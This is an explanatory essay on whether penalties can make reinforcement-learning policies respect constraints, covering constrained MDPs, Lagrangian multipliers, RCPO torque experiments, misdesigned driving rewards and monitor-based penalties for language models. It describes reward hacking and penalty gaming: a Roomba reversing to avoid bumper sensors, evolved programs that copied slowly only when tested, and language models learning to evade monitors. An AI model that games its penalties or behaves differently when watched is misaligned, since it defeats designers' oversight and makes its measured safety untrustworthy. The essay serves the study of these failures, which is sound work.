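# Can a penalty make a trained policy respect a constraint without the policy gaming the penalty?

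## Penalties, constraints and the ways a penalty can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers call the program an agent, whether it steers a robot, plays a game or writes text. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In a toy problem the policy can be a table with one action for every situation. In current systems it is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and training changes the network so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. The goal is to maximize total reward over time, so a good policy may take a small loss now for a larger gain later.

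Designers have to write a reward as a formula, a test or a model, and the result is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy while failing at what it stands for. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot task whose designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up a block and placing it is fairly hard, so the agent flipped the red block over instead. This brought the bottom face to the top and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

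Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming, but the terminology is still unsettled. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists reward gaming, reward overoptimization and reward tampering among the related terms, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at the reward or measurement mechanism itself. The choice of term matters little for penalties, because a penalty is a measurement mechanism and gaming it fits even the narrower definition.

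*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Training can then move from one policy to the other, raising the proxy reward while lowering the true one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this pattern in a small language model whose reward came from a second model with a known bias, for instance towards answers that praise themselves. After a certain point in training, the proxy reward kept rising while a clean reward, tracked for comparison, levelled off or fell. No hacking appeared in two other settings, perhaps because the model so rarely produced the behaviour that the bias would have rewarded.

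A common fix is to keep the reward unchanged and subtract a penalty whenever a measured quantity indicates the unwanted behaviour. In the Lego task, the penalty might apply when a block is upside down.

### Limits and prices

Many unwanted behaviours are matters of degree, and a designer may be content to hold them below some level. The standard way to state such a demand is the constrained Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the policy maximises reward while expected cost stays at or below a limit. Each step now yields two numbers, a reward r and a cost c. In the form that *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses, with d for the limit, the problem is

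$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Here π is the policy, 𝔼 is the average over everything that may happen when the agent follows it, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this framework as the standard one for safe learning. They pointed out that safety engineers also work by naming hazards and keeping the system away from them. They wanted the limit to hold during training as well as after it, since a robot learning in the real world can hurt someone before it finishes training.

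Ordinary training algorithms maximise a single number, so the usual next step folds the limit into the objective. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the textbook version:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big[J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big].$$

The multiplier λ is the weight on the penalty. For a given λ, the inner step finds the policy with the best total. The outer step then raises λ while the cost exceeds d and lowers it (never below zero) while the cost is below d.

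Now hold λ still. The product λd is the same for every policy, so it has no influence on which policy comes out best, and it can go. What remains is ordinary reinforcement learning on the penalised reward

$$\hat r = r - \lambda c.$$

The limit d no longer appears in the problem. If the designer fixes λ before training, the policy incurs whatever cost maximizes its penalized reward. Ray and colleagues raise the practical problem that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right λ before training starts. Restoring the limit means adjusting λ during training, as *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) does.

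### What the designer intends, what the instrument reads, what training uses

The letter c is also ambiguous, because "the constraint" often refers to three different things. The first is the constraint the designer intends. The second is the measured cost, the number a sensor, formula or model produces for how far the policy violates that constraint. The third is the penalty, the quantity that training subtracts from the reward.

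In one experiment by Tessler and colleagues, the goal, the constraint and the penalty all differed. They wanted simulated robots to walk without wearing out their motors. The constraint limited the average motor torque to 25%. The penalty was λ times a discounted sum of the torque at each step, which the learning algorithm can estimate more easily than an average over the whole run. They still used the true average to adjust λ, and their proof that training ends within the limit assumes that the average satisfies the limit at every local minimum of the discounted sum.

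There may also be a gap between what the designer intends and what is measured, depending on the goal. The simulator measures average torque exactly, so there is no gap if the goal is to keep that low. But average torque is only a proxy for motor life, because one violent jerk can strip a gear while barely changing the average.

For language models, the measured cost comes from a monitor rather than a torque sensor. A monitor is a detector that flags unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a programming exercise or agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses two common kinds. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. A judge is a language model that reads the answer and grades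 it against written instructions, in this paper with a score from 0 to 10.

Researchers often summarise the quality of such a detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random bad example above a random good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Turning scores into flags also requires a threshold. Wong and colleagues set theirs so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of the good examples in a validation set. Both figures describe the detector on a fixed collection of examples, but training changes the examples the policy produces. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of detectors for cheating on code, therefore also requires that the scores of any monitor used as a penalty keep their meaning as the policy changes.

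When a monitor flags an answer, the designer can subtract a penalty from the answer's reward or drop the answer from the update, which is called screening. Much of this work trains with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. Wong and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 16 prompts at every step. If the monitor flags all 16 answers to a prompt and each receives the same penalty, the differences between their rewards stay the same, so the policy learns nothing from the penalty on that prompt.

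### Four ways to fail

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for safe learning, came with an example that illustrates all the failures. A self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, and the designer wants collisions to be rare. The trained policy can fall short of the designer's intent in four ways, each of which shows up differently in the numbers.

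| Failure | Measured cost | Intended constraint | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the penalty | above the limit | broken | high |
| Averaging out | within the limit on average | broken in particular cases | high |
| Gaming the penalty | low | broken | high |
| Giving up the task | low | respected | low |

A policy may violate a constraint when the penalty is smaller than the extra reward it gets from the violation. Suppose the car receives a reward of 10 per trip, and that careful driving completes four trips an hour without a collision while reckless driving completes six with one collision. With a penalty of 15 per collision, careful driving earns a net reward of 40 an hour and reckless driving earns 45, so training produces a reckless car. Any penalty above 20 reverses the result. Every collision is counted correctly and penalized, so this failure involves no deception. OpenAI's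 remedy is to choose an acceptable collision rate and raise the penalty until the car meets it.

A policy can meet a limit on average while far exceeding it in some conditions. Suppose the limit is one collision per 100 hours, and the car spends five of every 100 hours on ice, where it has a one-in-six chance of a collision each hour, and never collides elsewhere. The expected count is about 0.83 per 100 hours, which is inside the limit, but the rate on ice is nearly seventeen times what the limit allows. The standard problem permits this because it limits the mean of the total cost, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out. Whether this is a failure depends on the intention. An average may be all that one wants for a data centre's electricity bill, but it is plainly the wrong statistic for injuries. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions that limit the probability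 of a very costly run, apply in every state, or use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes CVaR as a replacement for the expected cost when rare, extreme events matter.

Gaming the penalty means lowering the measured penalty without respecting the intended constraint. For example, if a car's collision sensor is in the front bumper, the car can hit things with its side without being penalized. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot might switch off its vision so that it finds no messes, or cover them with something it cannot see through. The same tricks would work if the robot were instead penalized for every mess in view. The equivalent in language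 models is monitor evasion, which Wong and colleagues define as the model learning to respond in ways that specifically lower the monitor's accuracy.

Exploiting a faulty sensor is the only one of these failures that is gaming in the strict sense. Raising λ fixes a penalty that is too weak, but it may do harm when the sensor is faulty, because it increases the reward for any reduction in the measured cost, whether or not actual violations fall. The measured cost alone can't reveal the problem. If the sensor misses sideways collisions, a car that collides only sideways produces the same reading as one that has stopped colliding. Detecting gaming requires a second measurement that the policy wasn't trained on, such as a human inspection or a ground-truth label.

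A policy gives up the task when the penalty outweighs anything it can earn from the task. A car that stays parked, for example, has no collisions. Tessler and colleagues note in a proof that a robot applying zero torque satisfies every torque limit, and Ray and colleagues warn that an agent may fail to learn anything if the penalty is too severe. Published counts of gaming sometimes include such runs. Wong and colleagues class a run as hacking the monitor if the model's rate of correct answers falls below half its rate before training. This is understandable, because the policy has avoided flags in a way nobody wanted. But if the useless answers contain no cheating, the policy has respected the constraint, and the run should count as giving up the task.

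### A penalty is another proxy

Designers add a penalty because the reward is an imperfect proxy for what they want. But the penalty relies on a measured cost, which is itself a proxy for the intended constraint, so it has the same kind of weakness as the reward. A second penalty for gaming the first would have it too. Ray and colleagues report this as the main criticism of their own framework: someone must also design the cost functions, mistakes in them can produce unsafe agents, and the method may only move the problem from the reward to the costs.

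They reply that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s still helps. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, whereas a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, so designers can develop it once and reuse it. They offer this as a conjecture. It is sensible, but it concerns how well a constraint transfers between tasks. If a sensor has a blind spot, reusing the sensor carries the blind spot into every new task.

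In the Lego task, deducting reward for an upside-down block rules out flipping it, but the block can still end up high and upright without being on the blue one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a further requirement, that the two blocks line up, and note that it is easy to miss one of these criteria.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on a now archived site about AI alignment, generalises the point. If an agent's best option under its objective is an undesirable act, and its programmers add a penalty for that act, the agent's new best option is likely to be the most similar act that the penalty does not cover. The essay's example is an imagined AI with the goal of making people happy. When its programmers penalise giving people heroin, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise a list of drugs, it tries to invent one that is not on the list.

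The essay states three preconditions for the argument. First, the agent must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so that it still has reason to take other routes when one is blocked. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring options, unlike noughts and crosses, where one can forbid the centre square and check that no other square is strategically almost the same. Third, the designers must lack an exact statement of what they value. A chess program doesn't need endless patches because the rules define what counts as a win.

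Commenters raised two nearly opposite objections. One commenter, addressed in the thread as Paul, thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build systems that maximise X and exclude bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, since the approach "looks totally doomed". The other objection, from the discussion around a follow-up post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, is that people who patch today's chatbots know their systems well enough to write a fairly general patch, or to see when the model itself needs fixing. Practice has gone against the first objection, at least for systems of modest power. Researchers now regularly try detecting reward hacking with a monitor and penalising it, which Wong and colleagues describe as the simplest approach to the problem. The second objection is an empirical claim that may well be true of some penalties and false of others.

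Theory doesn't settle whether a policy will game a penalty. Skalse and colleagues proved that no interesting proxy is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, but they call their definition conservative and leave open how safe a hackable proxy might be under limited optimisation. A penalty can have loopholes that training never finds, or that earn the policy less reward than obeying the constraint would. The regress also stops wherever the instrument measures exactly what the designer cares about, as a simulator does with torque if torque is all that matters.

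## Hand-written penalties in robots, games and driving

A driving simulator can register every collision, so a crash penalty need not miss any, but the designer still has to decide how large the penalty should be. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked what penalties researchers had chosen. They gathered 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described the problem its agent was trained to solve, so they got the missing details of the other nine by writing to the researchers.

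### The price of a crash

Without training any cars, Knox and colleagues calculated each reward function's total for three imaginary trips: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked. Presumably everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it out to a certain crash, but seven of the nine functions that allowed the calculation gave the crash a higher total. The tenth function was excluded because a collision seems to be impossible in its task.

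The reward function published with CARLA, an open simulator of city driving, gives 1 point for every metre of progress. It deducts about 2 points for a crash that leaves the car entirely in the wrong lane, which two metres of driving offset. Nearly all of that deduction is for being in the wrong lane, since the deduction for total collision damage is only 0.00002. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route gets 501 points, while a parked car gets 0. Another function for city driving gives up to 1 point every tenth of a second and deducts 1 for a crash, so the car can make up for a crash in one such interval. One of the seven functions comes from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

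A car trained on the CARLA reward function has no reason to seek out crashes. Finishing the route earns a reward of 1,003, and a crash ends the trip and forfeits the rest. But the function can't be used to rule that a car is too dangerous to drive, because a car that is certain to crash halfway still scores higher than one that never sets off.

The other two functions do rank the parked car above the crash, so for them one can ask how much crashing they tolerate. Let S, C and I be the totals for the successful, crashing and idle trips. A policy that succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway scores exactly as well as a parked car when

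$$pS + (1-p)C = I, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{I - C}{S - I}.$$

The left side of the second equation is the number of successful trips per crash at the point of indifference.

One of the two functions comes from a 2018 paper on crossing road intersections. It pays 1 for reaching the other side, deducts 10 for a collision and deducts 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passes. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing is about 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, or 20 time steps. Success then earns S = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a crash halfway earns C = −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that never moves waits out the 20-second time limit, which is 100 steps, so I = −1. Putting these in gives

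$$\frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 1} = \frac{9.1}{1.8} \approx 5.06.$$

About five successful crossings offset one crash. At that rate, the car covers 5.56 × 0.02 km, or roughly 0.11 km, per collision, including the half crossing that ends in the crash. Any policy that crashes less often than once every 110 metres scores better than not driving.

The exact figure depends on the assumptions, but no reasonable adjustment makes the function strict. For example, the same paper allows 60 seconds in scenarios where the car's view is blocked. Waiting then reduces the reward by 3, and if nothing else changes, the threshold drops to just under 50 metres per crash.

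The strictest of the nine, from a 2019 system for driving through crowds called LeTS-Drive, breaks even at 1.02 km per crash. (The appendix prints a crash total of −515.71 for it, which would give about 0.2 km, but the reward formula it quotes gives about −2,342, which reproduces the 1.02.) Knox and colleagues compared this with an estimate for drunk teenagers. They took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, the worst of any age group, and multiplied it by 37 to allow for drunkenness, which gives about one crash every 2,000 km. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as that and still break even under the LeTS-Drive function. For the intersection function to break even at the drunk teenager's crash rate, its crash penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

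The simulator counts the crashes correctly, but the penalty is too small to outweigh the reward a policy can get by driving in ways that cause them. However, this evidence is about the reward functions, and some of the trained cars may have driven better than those functions required.

Trial-and-error tuning helps explain why the crash penalties were so low. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the agent learned to drive acceptably, and a low crash penalty makes that easier. Early in training the policy drives so badly that, under a heavy penalty, it scores better by not driving at all, so it may settle into standing still and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but think it avoidable. Designers can start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small crash weight and raise it to its true value as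 the driving improves. (*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, the subject of the next section, also adjusts the weight during training, but according to how much the policy violates the constraint.) Their answer seems right, because a weight that helps an untrained policy learn is a poor guide to how many crashes people would accept from the finished car.

### Penalties that are too light, in trained policies

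In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether policies exploit a badly weighted penalty by training them in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed reward functions and paired each with a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted. They trained policies on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. They also varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment, to see whether more capable policies did more damage.

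In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five it fell suddenly, because networks above a certain size learned a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic simulation, the flawed reward was the average speed of all cars, although the designer wanted short journeys. Small networks learned to merge their car onto the highway. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which left its passengers stuck but meant that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down.

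That reward measured the wrong thing. For four of the nine flaws, the reward contained the right terms, and the only error was giving one of them too little weight.

| Environment | Term given too little weight | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | acceleration | no |
| Traffic | lane changes | yes, suddenly, in larger networks |
| COVID-19 response | harm to health | no |
| Riverraid | smooth movement | not with larger networks, but with longer training |

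So a penalty that is too light doesn't always lead to trouble. Four cases are too few to estimate how often it does, especially since the researchers chose the weights. The two bad cases are a problem for anyone who tunes by trial and error, because either penalty could have looked adequate in a trial with a small network or a short training run. In both cases, the policy again broke the constraint and took the penalty. Every lane change was penalized, but a capable enough policy gained more reward from the lane changes than it lost to the penalty.

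Some agents trained on the game Riverraid also gave up the task. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping their plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks mostly did well on both rewards, because they flew more skilfully and collected points for passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on. The frozen plane respected the constraint because it didn't shoot, but it didn't play the game. The loophole was in the reward for survival, and the shooting penalty worked as intended.

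### A blind sensor and an exact one

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public collection to which anyone can submit entries, includes a simple case of a policy gaming a penalty. The owner of a Roomba vacuum cleaner connected it to a neural network, hoping it would learn to get around without bumping into things. The owner rewarded speed and deducted reward whenever a bumper sensor registered a hit. The robot learned to drive in reverse, because it had no bumpers on the back to register hits.

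The collection traces the story to a tweet by someone using the name Custard Smingleigh, which it found through a Tumblr blog. It cites no paper, code or measurements. The story is an anecdote, and it omits the most useful number, how often the reversing robot hit the furniture. If it happened as told, the robot gamed the penalty in the strict sense, because it reduced the penalty to zero by turning its sensors away from the collisions. Unlike a larger penalty, a bumper sensor on the back would have helped.

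The same collection includes better-documented cases. In a 2004 paper, Peter Vamplew described a Lego robot that could turn left, turn right or go forward, and that earned reward for staying on a track. When it reached a bend, it learned to go back along the straight section by alternating left and right turns, although it had no reverse action. That robot exploited a reward, but a case from 2001 involved a limit. A researcher studying self-copying computer programs wanted to cap how fast they multiplied, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Programs evolved that copied slowly in the test and quickly outside it. He then randomised the test's inputs to make the test harder to recognise, and programs evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them passed. His rule was closer to screening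 than to a penalty, since it removed programs instead of lowering their scores, but it could be gamed in the same way.

A hand-written penalty can also simply work. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Nothing in this reward required the hiders to stay nearby. According to OpenAI's own account, which *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. (Pan and colleagues retell this without the words "in rare cases", which makes it sound like the usual outcome.)

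Baker and colleagues deducted 10 from the reward of any agent that went outside an 18-metre square. An agent gains only 2 per step by being hidden rather than seen, so if the deduction applies at every step outside, running away loses more reward than it gains. The paper implies that the penalty stopped agents from running away, but doesn't report how often they crossed the boundary. This penalty had two advantages over the Roomba's: the simulator records each agent's exact position, and the constraint concerned only position. None of the four failures applies.

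The agents still found many other flaws to exploit. After 380 million games, seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was off the ground. Seekers also found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. Hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. There is no sign that the boundary penalty caused any of this. Surfing and launching relied on flaws in the physics that no penalty covered. Removing ramps comes closer to exploiting a gap in the penalty itself, which applied when agents left the arena but not when ramps did. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking objects outside.

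The researchers tried another boundary penalty in a variant where seekers scored by eating food in the middle of the arena and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. They hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food, and deducted 1 from hiders who went too close to the outer wall. Each game began with a preparation phase in which only the hiders could move. The hiders used it to push the seekers into a corner and fence them in with boxes. They avoided the penalty because it applied only after the preparation phase. Their strategy kept the food safe, so it wasn't clearly a failure, but they didn't build the fort that the researchers wanted.

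## Reward Constrained Policy Optimization: torque limits on simulated robots

In most of the cases so far, a person chose the weight on the penalty and training did not change it. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), a 2018 algorithm by Tessler and colleagues, adjusts this weight, the multiplier λ, during training. They propose it as a remedy for agents that exploit loopholes and misspecifications in their reward. RCPO still relies on a penalty, so it works only if the policy cannot lower the penalty while breaking the limit, and its main theorem assumes this condition holds.

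### Three learners at three speeds

RCPO trains a policy, a critic and a multiplier at once. The policy chooses actions. The critic is a second neural network that estimates how much penalised reward the policy will go on to collect from any state (a situation the agent can observe). The multiplier is a single number that starts at zero in the robot experiments.

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the simulator records a reward r and a cost c at every step.
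2. The algorithm computes the penalised reward r − λc for each step.
3. The critic moves its estimate for each state towards the penalised reward the agent just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.
4. The policy changes so that actions become more probable if they brought more penalised reward than the critic expected.
5. The multiplier changes in proportion to how far the policy is from the limit:

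$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

Here J_C is the quantity the designer wants to limit, d is the limit and η is a small step size. If average torque is 35% and the limit is 25%, λ rises each round in proportion to the 10-point excess. If torque then drops to 20%, 5 points below the limit, λ falls each round by half as much as it rose before.

The critic builds each estimate from its estimate for the next state, so it can learn a discounted sum of costs but not an average over a whole run or the probability of a crash. The policy therefore trains on the discounted sum, which Tessler and colleagues call the guiding penalty, while updates to λ use the original constraint.

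In the theory, the critic learns fastest and the multiplier λ slowest. The policy can then be updated as if the critic's estimates were correct, and λ changes only after the policy has adapted to its previous value. The published settings for the robots give the multiplier by far the lowest learning rate (0.0000005), but the critic's rate (0.00015) is below the policy's (0.0003), so the critic was nominally slower than the policy.

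Tessler and colleagues tested what the critic adds by comparing RCPO with a version that estimates everything from complete runs. In both versions, a simulated rover had to cross a small grid from one top corner to the other. The short route passes more rocks, and the rover moves in a random direction 5% of the time. RCPO learned faster and its results varied less, whether the probability of hitting a rock was limited to 1% or 50%. The rover learned a safer path under the tighter limit.

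### The assumption that excludes gaming

The main result, Theorem 2, is that RCPO converges with probability one to a policy that satisfies the original constraint, provided that every local minimum of the guiding penalty also satisfies it. A local minimum is a policy for which no small change to the network lowers the guiding penalty. The theorem also assumes that λ has no cap and that the step sizes meet some technical conditions.

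The proof relies on λ rising for as long as the policy breaks the constraint. As λ grows, the task reward matters less, until the policy is in effect only reducing the guiding penalty. It then reaches a local minimum of that penalty, which by assumption satisfies the constraint.

A gamed penalty is a counterexample to the assumption, because the policy has driven the penalty as low as it will go and still violates the constraint. Suppose the Roomba that learned to drive backwards had a guiding penalty that counted hits on the front bumper, while λ responded to an overhead camera that counted every collision. In reverse, the robot would register no bumper hits, so the guiding penalty would be at a minimum, but the camera would still count too many collisions. The multiplier λ would then grow without limit, and each increase would only raise the penalty for front-bumper hits.

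In an appendix, Tessler and colleagues describe what happens when the assumptions fail. If the original constraint has local minima above the limit, training still converges, but the policy may not meet the limit. The penalty then only pushes the policy toward the limit, with a strength that depends on the largest permitted λ. If the guiding penalty has minima that violate the constraint, they say it isn't safe to use. They suggest instead using complete runs to estimate which policy changes would reduce the original constraint's value, which means giving up the critic and using more data.

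That repair would help the imaginary Roomba, because the camera counts correctly. It would not help if the camera had a blind spot. The word "feasible" in the theorem refers to the measured J_C, so any gap between that number and what the designer intends lies outside the proof. (Such gaps are the normal situation for language models whose cost is a learned harm score.)

The assumption is easy to accept for torque, because zero torque minimises both the guiding penalty and the average torque. Tessler and colleagues add that gradual training must be able to reach such a policy from any starting point.

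### Six robots and a 25% limit

The robots were six standard models from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and each trained for a million steps. Tessler and colleagues also trained the same robots with λ fixed at 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table compares RCPO's final torque and reward with those of an unpenalised robot and of the best fixed λ that stayed within the limit.

| Robot | RCPO | No penalty (λ = 0) | Best fixed weight within 25% |
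|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24.0%, reward 72.7 | 30.4%, reward 94.4 | λ = 100: 2.4%, reward 11.7 |
| Walker2d | 25.2%, reward 591.6 | 24.6%, reward 3,364.1 | λ = 0: 24.6%, reward 3,364.1 |
| Hopper | 26.0%, reward 1,138.5 | 31.5%, reward 2,610.7 | λ = 0.1: 15.7%, reward 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 24.3%, reward 606.1 | 28.6%, reward 617.1 | none |
| HalfCheetah | 26.7%, reward 1,547.1 | 37.8%, reward 2,989.5 | λ = 0.1: 13.9%, reward −0.4 |
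| Ant | 15.2%, reward 1,031.5 | 36.7%, reward 1,313.1 | λ = 0.1: 16.6%, reward 1,012.2 |

RCPO met the limit on Swimmer, Humanoid and Ant. On the other three it finished between 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points above the limit, which would make little difference to a motor. Tessler and colleagues describe the six results as feasible or near feasible, although in the caption to their learning curves they count a result as valid only at or below the limit.

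RCPO's strongest result is on HalfCheetah. A fixed penalty weight of 0.00001 left torque at 40.8%, and a weight of 0.1 produced a robot that stopped performing the task. RCPO ended between these extremes, with about half the unpenalised reward. On Humanoid, none of the four fixed weights met the torque limit. Even a weight of 100 left torque at 30.5%, which is more than the robot used with no penalty.

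RCPO did badly on Walker2d. The robot trained without a penalty used only 24.6% torque, which was already within the limit. The robot trained with RCPO used slightly more torque and earned less than a fifth as much reward. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this exception but don't explain it. Perhaps torque exceeded the limit earlier in training, which raised λ, and the policy got stuck in a poor way of walking.

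The comparison with fixed weights is also coarse. The weights jump by a factor of 10,000 and then by 1,000, and a value in between, such as 0.001, might have done well on Hopper or HalfCheetah. There is firmer evidence that the same weight affects robots very differently, since 0.1 stops HalfCheetah from moving but leaves Swimmer's torque at 32.8%. The final figures have no error bars, and some move in the wrong direction. For example, raising the weight from zero to 0.00001 increased Swimmer's torque from 30.4% to 37.4%. If that increase is noise, the three small overshoots and the narrow successes on Swimmer and Humanoid are weak evidence too.

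The simulated robots could not game the penalty because it was based on the joint torques that the policy itself outputs, so the policy could lower it only by applying less torque. The paper is motivated by loopholes in rewards, but this experiment tested its method on a penalty that had none. The results are good evidence about whether training can find a workable penalty weight, but they don't show how well RCPO would work with a faulty measurement of the cost.

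### A limit that no fixed weight can express

A fixed penalty weight can fail even when the sensor is perfect and the designer has unlimited time to tune the weight. Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. If the agent picks A with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the best permitted policy is p = 0.5.

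With a fixed weight λ, the agent maximises

$$p - \lambda p = (1-\lambda)\,p.$$

For any λ below 1, the best choice is p = 1, so the policy accepts the penalty and reaches twice the limit. For any λ above 1, the best choice is p = 0, so the policy gives up the task and earns nothing. At λ = 1 the expression is zero for every p, so the 50/50 mixture ties with every other policy, including the one that always picks A. No fixed weight therefore makes the 50/50 mixture the only optimum.

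The problem is not limited to this small example. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state, but a constrained problem may need a policy that randomises. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that the right fixed multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives another small example, in which the optimal probability is two-thirds.

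*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that a quite natural task has the same defect. An agent monitors two regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From a region it can stay or return to base, and from the base it must go to one of the regions. Flipping a coin at every step solves the task exactly, with a third of the time in each place. With fixed weights, the agent either returns to base as often as it can, which leaves too little time for the regions, or sits in one region forever. When both weights equal 1, every policy scores the same.

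The best permitted policy is always among these tied policies. Constrained reinforcement learning problems have no duality gap, so the version with a penalty and the version with a limit have the same best achievable reward. But as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, knowing the right λ may not help in choosing among the tied policies.

Outside reinforcement learning, there may be no penalty weight at which the correct answer is even tied for optimal. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1. With a weight below 1, the penalised problem gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit. With a weight above 1, it gives x = 0, which satisfies the limit by a wide margin but has the worst possible objective. At exactly 1, these two solutions tie, and the correct answer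 is not among the optima.

### Multipliers that keep moving

RCPO adjusts λ during training, but the same problem can still occur. In the two-action example, suppose λ starts at 0 and changes each round by 0.3 times the excess cost, and the policy always adopts the best response to the current λ. The agent first picks A, the cost is 1, and λ rises by 0.15 each round. After seven rounds λ is 1.05 and the agent switches to B. The cost drops to 0, λ falls to 0.9, and the agent goes back to A, alternating from then on. Its average cost over those alternating rounds is exactly 0.5, but whenever training stops, the finished policy either always picks A or always picks B.

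This is typical of the whole approach, known as Lagrangian relaxation. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that standard methods guarantee only that the average of the policies during training approaches the optimum, not that the last policy does. They trained a simulated walker with an upper limit on its height. The learning curves looked steady when averaged over several runs, but a single run swung between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

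Tessler and colleagues shrank the multiplier's learning rate over time to avoid oscillations. Their convergence proof refers to the limiting policy for each λ. The two-action example has no single limiting policy at λ = 1, the value λ hovers around, so the proof doesn't seem to cover that example.

Averaging the policies would solve the problem in theory, but averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their behaviour. Moskovitz and colleagues instead change how both the policy and the multiplier learn. Each update uses twice the current gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) minus the previous one, as a guess at how the other will change. They prove that the final policy then converges in an idealised version of the problem, and that changing only one of the two update rules isn't enough.

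### Letting the policy see the multiplier or the running cost

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and use it. They make λ part of what the policy observes, a technique called state augmentation. They train the policy on many randomly drawn values of λ, so it learns a good response to each. After training, λ rises and falls with how far the agent has fallen behind its requirements. In the monitoring task, λ for a region records how much more time the agent needs to spend there, and when that shortfall grows large enough, the agent goes to the region.

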